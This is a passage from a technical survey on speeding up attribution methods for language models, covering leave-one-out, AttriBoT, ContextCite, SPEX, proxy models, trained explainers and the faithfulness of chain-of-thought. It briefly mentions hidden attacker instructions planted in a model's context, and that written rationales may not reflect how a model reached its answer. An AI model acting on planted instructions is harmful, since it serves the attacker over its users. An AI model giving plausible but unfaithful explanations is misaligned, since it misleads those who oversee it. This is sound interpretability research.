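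These correlations overstate how closely the proxy matches the target. Most sources score near zero and a few score high, so a proxy that finds those few achieves most of the correlation. A harder test is to count how many of the target's outliers remain after pruning. When the 8-billion-parameter proxy kept only its ten highest-scoring sentences, out of about 41 on average, these included 85 percent of the target's outliers. The other 15 percent are lost because the target rescores only the sentences the proxy keeps.

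By the formulas above, combining caching, grouping and a billion-parameter proxy should be about 635 times as fast as exact leave-one-out in the example. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of more than 300-fold. Using a smaller proxy or keeping fewer groups increased speed but reduced accuracy. At any given amount of GPU time, AttriBoT agreed better with exact leave-one-out than the rival methods did, except on a second target, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, where adding up attention weights did better at the same speed. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse than proxies from the target's own family.

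At a 300-fold speedup, agreement with the sentences that human annotators marked in HotpotQA fell by only 10 percent, but agreement with the target model's own scores fell further. The faster method is therefore more useful for finding the evidence than for learning what the 70-billion-parameter model relied on, since a small model may find the evidence by itself.

Liu and colleagues also report that attribution is 30 times faster than generating the response. Llama took 18 GPU-seconds to answer an average HotpotQA question, so at that ratio attribution would take 0.6 GPU-seconds, while exact leave-one-out would take roughly 180. The comparison is between a small model that scores a finished answer and a large one that has to write it token by token. Still, it is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to attach an attribution to every answer, because attribution would add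 about 3 percent to the computing time.

### Fitting a line to random removals

ContextCite removes many source sentences at once, using random masks that keep each sentence with a probability of one half. It records the probability p of the original response under each mask, then fits a linear model to ln(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score.

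This is close to LIME, but ContextCite uses far fewer masks. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted weights for 98 sentences with 32 masks. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with 98 unknowns and 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. LASSO can find the right weights as long as few sentences matter, which was true of the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined, even when the context was long. In the Antarctica example, only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, as a linear model assumes.

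In the 70-billion-parameter example, 32 masks take 1.1×10¹⁶ operations, a third as many as leave-one-out. With 256 masks, the largest number tested, the method takes 2.6 times as many operations as leave-one-out. Caching would barely help, because a random mask usually removes text within the first few sentences, and the model has to recompute everything after that.

The tests used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scored sentences and measured how far the log-probability fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, because leave-one-out measures exactly that drop, so any advantage over it has to come from removing several sentences.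 ContextCite also works as a security check. When an attacker had hidden instructions in the context, it ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, whereas ContextCite estimates a sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing. These two quantities differ most when the context repeats information.

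### When the model returns only text

AttriBoT and ContextCite both need the probability of the original answer, but many commercial interfaces return only text. With those interfaces, the model has to generate a new answer for every altered prompt, and the program measures how much each one differs from the original. Generating an answer takes much longer than scoring an existing one, so the number of calls matters even more.

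*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) proposes a framework for this called MExGen. It uses a function called a scalarizer to turn each new answer into a number, for example by comparing the answer's word embeddings with those of the original answer (BERTScore). If the interface returns probabilities, the log-probability can serve as the scalarizer instead.

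MExGen reduces the number of model calls by scoring sentences first, then splitting a few of the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring again. Its main algorithm, C-LIME, perturbs only a few units at a time and fits a linear model, using a number of calls proportional to the number of units, for example ten per unit. At that rate, 50 sentences take 500 calls. If three of them are then split into ten phrases each, the second round has 77 units and takes 770 more. Starting with all 5,000 tokens would take 50,000. The first round alone still takes ten times as many calls as leave-one-out, so MExGen's call count is low only compared with LIME, which by default takes thousands of calls even for short texts.

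Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20 percent of the tokens, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where a larger area is better. L-SHAP, a second MExGen algorithm, estimates Shapley values using only subsets of neighboring units. They allowed PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library, at least as many model calls as either MExGen algorithm.

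| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

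With a tenth of the model calls, leave-one-out comes close to C-LIME in three of the five rows. It falls behind on Flan-UL2, the one model that Monteiro Paes and colleagues could query only for text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of ten news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Significantly more participants thought C-LIME explained the model better than L-SHAP, and BERTScore better than the log-probability. The second result is surprising because the log-probability comes from the model itself and held up best across measures in the automated tests. The researchers suggest that explanations may sometimes be just as good with text-only access, but they caution that the survey measured how faithful an explanation looks. Participants had no significant preference between sentence scores and the finer mixed scores, so a user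 could often stop after the first round.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of units much further. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, uses a language model to divide a programming request into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each requirement, and a parser to divide source code into statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight parts, which have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so exact Shapley values are feasible. Random sampling can reduce the number of calls further. With 12 parts, the limit in the paper's tests, an exact computation takes 4,096 calls.

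Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding irrelevant sentences to prompts, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences scores close to zero. This is weak evidence, because they kept only the prompts where the added sentence left the output unchanged, and any method based on removal is more likely to give the sentence a low score on such prompts. In a survey, 37 participants found the explanations useful, but the researchers recruited them from their own academic network.

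### Faster Shapley values for generated answers

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) keeps the full Shapley calculation and speeds up the model calls. For question answering over ten documents with 100 random orders, scoring documents takes about 1,000 calls, but scoring tokens takes one call per token for each order. On a single A100, one explanation took 20.3 hours with T5-XXL and 12.3 hours with the smaller T5-large.

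TextGenSHAP first scores documents, then sentences in the important documents, then words in the important sentences. This alone reduced the running time for T5-XXL to between two and five hours, depending on how much text it kept at each level.

The second saving, called speculative decoding, works because most altered prompts lead to an answer the model has already given. If the library prompt loses its parking sentence, the model will probably still write "Ten cents a day". The program stores all earlier answers in a tree and checks in one parallel pass whether the model would produce one of them. If not, it generates a new answer token by token. The answers are the same as with ordinary generation. Speculative decoding reduced the time to 1.1 hours for T5-XXL and 10 minutes for T5-large at the fastest settings. With ten orders instead of 100, T5-XXL took about five minutes.

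Document scores can be computed even faster with Fusion-in-Decoder, a model design that encodes each document separately. Removing one document doesn't change the encodings of the others, so the program computes them once and reuses them in every call. This cut the time for an explanation from more than five minutes to 8.5 seconds. The saving doesn't carry over to the decoder-only models that are now standard, because each document's activations in those models depend on the documents before it.

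Enouen and colleagues tested the scores by using them to rerank retrieved documents, not by deletion. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries, reranking raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5. Reranking with attention weights, which take a single model pass, raised it to 88.4.

### Redundant sentences

All the methods so far give each source one number, which doesn't show how sources interact. In the library example, two sentences, A and B, state the same fee. Suppose that removing both lowers the answer's log-probability by 3.7. The table compares this case with two others in which removing both sentences has the same effect.

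| Relation | Drop without A | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.85 and 1.85 | −3.7 |
| Each adds its own share | 1.85 | 1.85 and 1.85 | 1.85 and 1.85 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 3.7 | 3.7 and 3.7 | 1.85 and 1.85 | +3.7 |

Shapley values are the same in all three cases, and so are the weights of a linear model fitted to enough random masks. A reader who sees 1.85 twice can't tell whether deleting one sentence would change the answer completely, partly or not at all. To tell, the reader also needs the interaction, which is the amount by which the joint effect of including both sentences exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is negative when the sentences are redundant and positive when each has a larger effect with the other present.

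Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT's shortcuts can miss redundant sources. If A and B are in the same paragraph, removing the paragraph lowers the log-probability by 3.7, but the two sentence scores still add up to zero. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero and the program may discard them. Retrieval systems often return the same passage more than once, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before running any method based on leave-one-out. That works for copies but not so well for two sentences that state the same fact in different words. One extra pass without any context can at least reveal the problem. If every source scores zero but removing them all makes the answer improbable, some of them must be redundant.

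### Searching for interactions with SPEX

Fifty sources form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and 1,000 sources form 166 million triples. Older methods that test every combination can therefore handle only about 20 sources. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the full search by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves only a few sources.

They treat the model's output as a function f(S) of the set of sources S that remain, and write it as

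f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T. This is a Fourier transform for functions of sets. Each coefficient F(T) belongs to one combination of sources. If f measures log-probability relative to a prompt with neither fee sentence, the two sentences have a coefficient of 2.8 for the empty set and −0.9 each for A alone, B alone and the pair. The coefficient for the pair records the interaction, on a different scale from the table. Shapley values and most other scores follow from the coefficients by simple formulas.

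SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and each measurement gives the sum of the coefficients in one bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks, and each shift flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which sources the coefficient involves. The pattern of signs identifies that combination of sources. The shifts come from a standard error-correcting code, so SPEX can still recover the pattern when small coefficients in the same bin add noise. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the process on the remaining bins.

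The number of calls is about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n for n sources. This is large even for 100 sources, at about 25,500 calls, but it grows slowly, so 1,000 sources need only 1.5 times as many.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output over random masks that the explanation predicts. SPEX improved on single-source methods by up to 20 percent on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word scores treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. In a HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. However, R² is biased toward explanations that predict how the model behaves on badly damaged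 prompts, because a random mask removes about half of the text.

### ProxySPEX and what it adds to a linear fit

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls by about a factor of ten by also assuming that important interactions are usually hierarchical. This means that if three sources matter as a group, so do most of the pairs within the group. When they dropped one source at a time from the combinations with the largest coefficients, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest. The fee sentences fit this pattern, since A, B and the pair all have large coefficients. However, the evidence comes from sentiment classification and from matching images to captions, both with small models that don't generate text.

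ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. A tree splits on one source at a time, so it tends to find one member of a pair before the other, which suits hierarchical interactions. ProxySPEX then reads the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in the tests.

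For n sources, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. The table applies these mask counts to the 70-billion-parameter example, under the assumption that each masked source shrinks to a single token.

| Method | Calls for 50 sources | Operations | Time at an A100's nominal peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 1.1×10¹⁶ | 36 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 50 | 3.4×10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
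| ProxySPEX | 560 to 2,260 | 2.0×10¹⁷ to 7.9×10¹⁷ | 11 to 42 minutes |
| SPEX | about 22,000 | 7.6×10¹⁸ | 7 hours |

With the same masks, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15 to 25 percent higher than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve, because LASSO's linear model has no interaction terms. In the example of the fee sentences, a linear model can explain only two-thirds of the variation that they cause over random masks, however many masks it has, and a single interaction term explains the rest. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of masks. When Butler and colleagues used each method with 8n log₂ n masks to pick the most influential sources to remove, SPEX did better than LASSO only on film reviews.

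Total time fell less than the number of calls did, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the small sentiment model and five times as fast on the image model. The gain should be larger on big language models, where the calls take up most of the time. In simulations where the interactions had no hierarchy, the trees did poorly.

It is also hard to check whether the interactions are correct. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations in HotpotQA are a flat list. They mark which text a question needs, but not whether the pieces are interchangeable or work only together, so they can't confirm the interactions that SPEX adds. Kang and colleagues also concede that sorting through interactions by hand is slow.

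## Using a smaller model or a trained explainer instead

AttriBoT gets most of its speed from a proxy model, but the other removal methods query the target model dozens or thousands of times per answer. With a closed commercial model, every query costs money. Some researchers argue that the target only has to answer once, and that a cheaper substitute can then identify which parts of the prompt mattered. The substitute can be a smaller model, a compressed copy of the target, or an explainer trained in advance.

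### Smaller models in place of GPT-4o

In 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, so explaining one answer to a 1,000-token prompt with 5,000 LIME samples cost $12.50. In *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025) tested whether explanations computed on cheap models could be used for expensive ones. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples on 12 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, two Llama models, and seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then tested each model's explanations on all the others.

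For sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions, they predicted the target's answers to altered prompts using the linear model that LIME had fitted to the proxy's outputs. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions for GPT-4o, as a percentage of the accuracy that GPT-4o's own LIME explanations achieved.

| Proxy | Sentiment | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, where both models agree |
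|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 88% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | – | 64% | 83% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen also reached 92 percent on multiple choice, so a proxy ten times larger than the 7B model brought no gain. The last column shows the effect of a filter that uses the proxy only when it gives the same answer as the target.

This test is lenient. If a review stays positive in 90 percent of its altered copies, an explanation that always predicts "positive" is right 90 percent of the time, even if its word scores are useless. On 200 questions with short written answers, the researchers used a deletion test instead, and the explanations from the smallest Qwen scored 12.5 percent higher than GPT-4o's own. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to reveal more about GPT-4o than GPT-4o does, so the result more likely reflects noise in the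 sampled explanations, or short questions in which the same few words matter to every model.

A practical test gave clearer support for using a smaller model. The researchers prompted DeepSeek V3 with five worked examples and removed the least important examples until accuracy fell by more than a tenth. They could remove 83 to 96 percent as many examples using Qwen 7B's importance scores as using DeepSeek's own, depending on the school subject, and 59 to 84 percent as many when they chose examples at random.

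*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) also calls the closed model only once. GPT-4o mini writes the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then computes how probable that answer is under different masks. Keeping the answer fixed avoids the noise of generating a new one for every altered prompt. LIME's weighted linear fit then turns the probabilities into scores.

On 50 general-knowledge questions, RoPE-LIME picked out hand-labeled important words with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for an older method that queried GPT-4o mini 60 times per question. But people labeled the words they thought should matter. Qwen could rely on those words even if GPT-4o mini doesn't, so the test can't show whether RoPE-LIME explains GPT-4o mini.

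### When models agree on the answer but not the reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Surrogate Fidelity* by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, they computed the log-odds of the answer, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models as the r² of a straight line that predicts one model's numbers from the other's.

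Median agreement was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the removal scores. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the removal scores fell to 0.17. AttriBoT's 8-billion-parameter proxy matched its target much more closely, with an r² of 0.88, but both models came from the Llama family and the answers were often phrases from the text.

Part of the gap arises because the measure pools "yes" and "no" questions. Two models that both answer correctly have high log-odds on the "yes" questions and low log-odds on the "no" questions, which alone produces a high r². Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", agreement was 0.50 on log-odds and 0.43 on removal scores. Among the "no" questions, agreement was about the same on log-odds and removal scores. Where both models were right, agreement on removal scores rose to 0.56 for "yes" and 0.51 for "no". This supports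 the filter Liu, Yu and Zhang recommend, although a user without the correct answers can only check that the models give the same answer.

Chlenski and colleagues also measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open proxy for GPT-4o in their tests, identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of the questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, it did so 82 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question, which needs no model, would have been right 63 percent of the time, and choosing at random 29 percent. Qwen was right 47 percent of the time on the remaining questions and about 59 percent overall. Its confidence in its answer did not indicate whether the answer was right.

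A small model is therefore a reasonable way to find obvious evidence, but it works poorly for finding out why GPT-4o in particular gave an answer when several sentences each contributed a little.

### Using the proxy only to narrow the search

One response is to use the proxy to select the relevant parts of the input and the target to compute their scores. AttriBoT's pruning does this for leave-one-out. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does it for word-level explanations of long documents. Its proxy, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, runs LIME on the paragraphs of a contract and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It repeats this with the sentences in those paragraphs, and continues until only a small region is left. The target then runs LIME on that region, masking each word half of the time and leaving the rest of the contract unchanged.

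The deletion test removed the top 1 to 100 words and averaged the fall in the probability of the original answer. Higher is better.

| Method, with GPT-4o as the target | Contracts | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on the target, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy alone, 10,000 samples | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, proxy narrows the search | 0.481 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME, target narrows the search | 0.489 | 0.291 |

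The proxy scored zero, but so did LIME on the target. Both runs tried to estimate thousands of word scores from too few samples, so the zeros don't show how different the two models are or whether one can be used to explain the other. In the last two rows, GPT-4o did hardly better when it narrowed the search itself than when the proxy narrowed it, so the proxy rarely discarded words that mattered.

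Focus-LIME saves less money than its use of a proxy suggests, because every query to the target still contains the full document. A 6,000-word contract has about 8,000 tokens, so 1,000 queries would cost $20 at GPT-4o's 2025 price. AttriBoT's pruning reduces this cost by removing the discarded text from the queries, but then the target no longer answers from the whole document. Neither method can recover a passage that the proxy wrongly discards.

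### Compressed copies

Anyone who has the target's weights can make a copy that takes less memory and should behave much more like the target than a separate small model does. The usual technique is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter example take 35 GB instead of 140 GB, so they fit on one 80 GB card. Quantization doesn't reduce the number of operations per pass or the number of passes an explanation method requires, which can be in the thousands.

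*Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) recommends compression because smaller models make explanations use less energy, but its experiments test a different approach. Quantization changes every weight slightly, which can change an attribution even if the answer stays the same. In the library example, a small error would leave the fee sentence, which scores 3.7, in first place, but it could easily reverse the order of two sentences that score 0.10 and 0.15. A quantized copy that matches the original's accuracy on benchmarks may therefore still give different attributions.

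In Chlenski and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed more than any other pair, with an r² of 0.96 on log-odds but 0.83 on removal scores. This gives a rough idea of how much closely related models can differ. These two differ in their training, so a quantized copy is probably closer to its original than they are to each other. An operator can check by running leave-one-out on both the quantized and original models for a sample of prompts. If the operator already serves the quantized model to users, that is the model to explain, and no approximation is needed.

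### Learning to predict attributions

Schwarzenberg and colleagues proposed training a network, which they call an Empirical Explainer, to predict the scores that a slow explanation method would give. The network starts as a copy of the classifier it explains, with a new output layer that gives one score per token. It learns from thousands of explanations computed with integrated gradients or sampled Shapley values. After training, it needs one forward pass per explanation.

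They trained four of these explainers for classifiers from the BERT generation. One classifier, based on XLNet, predicted whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Computing sampled Shapley values for about 10,000 test examples took 48 hours, while the explainer took two minutes, partly because it ran on many examples at once. The explainer's scores were closer to Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders than a separate estimate from 10 orders was. For another classifier, the explainer's scores were closer than even an estimate from 19 orders.

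The paper reports that training took less than seven hours and that the savings quickly outweigh this time. But the XLNet explainer also needed Shapley values for nearly 100,000 training examples, which took more than 600 GPU-hours to compute. An explainer trained this way saves compute only after it has explained more examples than it was trained on.

The explainer's errors also follow a pattern. In one positive film review, the explainer gave the word "tormented" a strongly negative score, while integrated gradients gave it a score near zero. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned how such words usually affect the prediction and applied this to a review where it didn't hold.

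Later work avoids the need for finished Shapley values. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network φ to make

[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

small on average, where the sum runs over the sources i in a random subset S of the input x, and v is the target's output for a subset. This is KernelSHAP's regression with the same weights on subsets, except that a network supplies the coefficients for every input instead of a new fit for each one. Training needs only the target's outputs on masked inputs.

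Ian Covert and colleagues later extended the idea to other attributions by training on noisy estimates. If the estimates are right on average, a network trained to minimize squared error learns that average, so much of the noise cancels out. This probably also explains how an Empirical Explainer could beat sampling 19 random orders, since each new sample adds its own noise and the network adds much less.

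### Learning which attention heads to trust

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed as a faster successor to ContextCite, replaces the explainer network with a single number per attention head. A source's score is

Σ θₕ × Attnₕ(source),

where Attnₕ is the attention that head h pays to the source while writing the answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head. The sum runs over all heads in all layers.

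Suppose one attention head puts 0.6 of its attention on the library's fee sentence and 0.1 on the parking sentence, while another puts 0.1 on the fee sentence and 0.7 on the parking sentence. A plain average gives the fee sentence 0.35 and the parking sentence 0.40, so the parking sentence ranks higher. If training gives the first head a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0, because only the first predicts the effect of removing a sentence, the fee sentence scores 1.2 and the parking sentence 0.2.

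Chlenski and colleagues' results show why the weights are necessary. Attention averaged over heads was almost the same in all the open models they tested (median r² of 0.90), but it predicted only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the removal scores.

To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the target model on 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, for a total of 64,000 forward passes. They chose the weights whose predictions correlated best with the measured changes. An explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass on Llama 3.1 8B, even with fused attention, because the program recomputes only the attention weights it needs. This timing assumes that the hidden states from the original run are still in memory; otherwise, the program has to run the model again.

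AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each answer with many masks, and better than gradients or average attention. It worked on two small models that answered questions or wrote summaries, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where it traced answers to earlier reasoning. Using AT2 to drop irrelevant passages from HotpotQA prompts improved the model's answers more than choosing the passages with a 32-mask linear fit did.

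AT2 stays closer to the target model than the other substitutes here because it uses the target's own attention on the prompt being explained. It needs access to that attention, so it can't explain a closed model.

### Explainers for closed models

ESCI needs only the text of prompts and responses. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, first train a network to give a low number, called the energy, to prompts and responses that belong together. It learns by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones, including fragments from different conversations. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences x_S for a chosen part y of the response by minimizing

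E(x_S, y) − E(the other sentences, y) + λ × (size of the selection).

The selected sentences should fit the response and the rest should not, while the last term keeps the selection small. The whole system has 181 million parameters and produces an explanation in a single pass, without calling the target model.

The energy network learned to distinguish real connections from shared topics. Rezaee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 500 cases that pair a true source with a distractor on the same subject, and the network ranked the true source above the distractor in 95 percent of them. When trained without the mismatched fragments, it did so in only 57 percent.

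The evidence that ESCI matches the target's behavior is weaker. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies from lists of facts, ESCI's top sentence was among leave-one-out's top choices 58 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for simple string matching. In the reverse comparison, leave-one-out's top sentence was among ESCI's top choices only 26 percent of the time. The basic version of ESCI also learns only which sentences tend to go with which responses, without data on what happens when a sentence is missing, so its selections are closer to corroborative citations than to causes. An optional training stage does query the target with masked prompts.

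Rule of Thumb, from Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, explains classifications, such as whether a résumé passes a filter. It fits one model to the target's past decisions:

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ),

where C(x) is the target's output, F converts a sum to a probability, G is the starting guess, and fⱼ is what feature j adds. During training, the program randomly hides features so that the formula gives a sensible guess from any part of the input. For text, each token's embedding serves as a feature. This takes about as long as fitting the formula without hidden features, and needs no queries beyond the decisions the target has already made. SHAP makes 500 extra queries per explanation by default, and LIME makes 5,000.

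Rawal and colleagues calculate that, once trained, their method can produce 13 million explanations in the time SHAP takes for one. On court rulings classified by a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, its scores matched human annotations slightly better than SHAP's, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.47 for random scores.

A Rule of Thumb score measures how much a feature helps someone predict the target's decision, which can differ from the effect of removing the feature. Suppose a filter looks only at job titles, but most people with the right title also mention Linux. "Linux" then gets a positive score, although deleting the word would not change the filter's decision. The method can also score features that the target never received. These scores are useful in an audit for bias, but misleading to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

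### When training pays off

If training takes T queries, the old method takes c queries per explanation, and the trained explainer takes e, then the trained explainer uses fewer queries in total after more than T / (c − e) explanations. The table uses e ≈ 0. It compares AT2's 64,000 passes with the 20,000 queries of an explainer like ESCI, where 20,000 is an illustrative figure.

| Method replaced | Queries per explanation | Break-even at 20,000 queries | Break-even at 64,000 queries |
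|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1,000 | 20 | 64 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 625 | 2,000 |
| Leave-one-out, 15 sentences | 16 | 1,250 | 4,000 |

The number of explanations a trained explainer needs to make up for its training compute varies by a factor of more than 60, depending on the method it replaces. An explainer that replaces LIME breaks even in an afternoon of use, but one that replaces leave-one-out on short prompts may take months at a small company. Breaking even takes longer still against faster methods. DeltaTrace takes about as much arithmetic as five forward passes, so AT2 would need roughly 14,000 explanations to break even with it.

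ESCI's training data consists of full responses, and a query that generates one takes longer than a query that scores an existing answer. However, a company that logs its users' prompts and the model's responses already has most of this data. AT2 and ESCI are each trained for one target model, so a company that switches to a new model has to repeat the training.

### Checking the substitute against the target

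A company can verify a substitute's explanation with two calls to the target. The first removes the selected sentences, which should change the answer, and the second keeps only those sentences, which should leave the answer the same. If a proxy picks the parking sentence as the reason for "Ten cents a day", both checks fail. If the prompt states the fee twice and the proxy picks only one of the statements, the first check fails and the second passes, which reveals the redundancy. Running both checks on every explanation raises the break-even point against leave-one-out from 1,250 explanations to about 1,430.

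Checks on individual answers matter most for inputs unlike the training data. Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested their explainers only on the kind of data the explainers were trained on, and called for tests on other kinds. AT2 did about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task itself, which is good evidence that its weights carry over to new subjects. But its test sets contain ordinary questions and documents. A web page with hidden instructions is a harder case, particularly for a proxy, because a small model may not follow an instruction that the target followed. Its explanation would then leave out the line that caused the behavior.

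## Rationales the model writes and rationales selected from the input

A user can ask the target model to explain itself instead of relying on a substitute. The target writes a rationale of a few hundred tokens, and the user needs no access to its weights, activations or token probabilities. If the key-value cache is still in memory, writing 300 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter example takes about 4.2×10¹³ operations, which is 6 percent of one forward pass over the 5,000-token context.

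Operation counts understate the GPU time a model needs to write a rationale, because hardware that isn't serving many users at once has to read all 140 GB of weights for each token it generates. In the AttriBoT tests, writing an answer took about 30 times as much GPU time as the fastest attribution, so writing an explanation of the same length would also take far more. Written rationales have clearer advantages in that they need almost no extra memory, no special software and no access to the model beyond a chat interface.

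Many researchers already treat the rationales a model writes as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looks at 1,000 papers that use chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. It estimates that 244 of them also present chain of thought as a way to interpret the model, and argues that this is a mistake.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

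When the library model is asked what a book three days late will cost, it may write "Three days at ten cents a day is 30 cents" and then answer "30 cents". The answer tokens attend to this reasoning, so it can affect them. If the user asks "Why?" after the answer, the explanation cannot affect that answer. The model writes it from the prompt, the answer and whatever its stored activations still contain. An explanation such as "Because the second sentence gives the fee" may be the true reason, or it may only sound plausible to a reader.

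Using a model's reasoning as the explanation takes no extra compute if the model reasons anyway. Otherwise, it takes far more than a short explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured median reasoning lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens in 12 open-weight reasoning models.

A model's answer can also be independent of the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this with a puzzle in which every intermediate step has one correct value. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave the answer that follows from the wrong arrangement 16 to 18 percent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so 97 to 100 percent of the time.

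Skill explains part of this difference, since a model that can't track the swaps can't carry an error forward. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct, the smallest models still followed the edit just 39 to 44 percent of the time.

The larger models depend on their written steps here because, without them, they did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps. On easier questions, a model may have its answer before it writes anything. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that used activations to show that models reach an answer early and then continue generating reasoning.

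### Self-explanations tested on matching records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with methods that query the model repeatedly. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether "Nikon D850, full-frame CMOS" and "Nikon D750, CMOS" are the same camera. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on seven public benchmarks and three synthetic datasets that the models couldn't have seen in training.

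In a single call, each model gave its answer, a score for every feature, and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. A feature was a whole field or a single word. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

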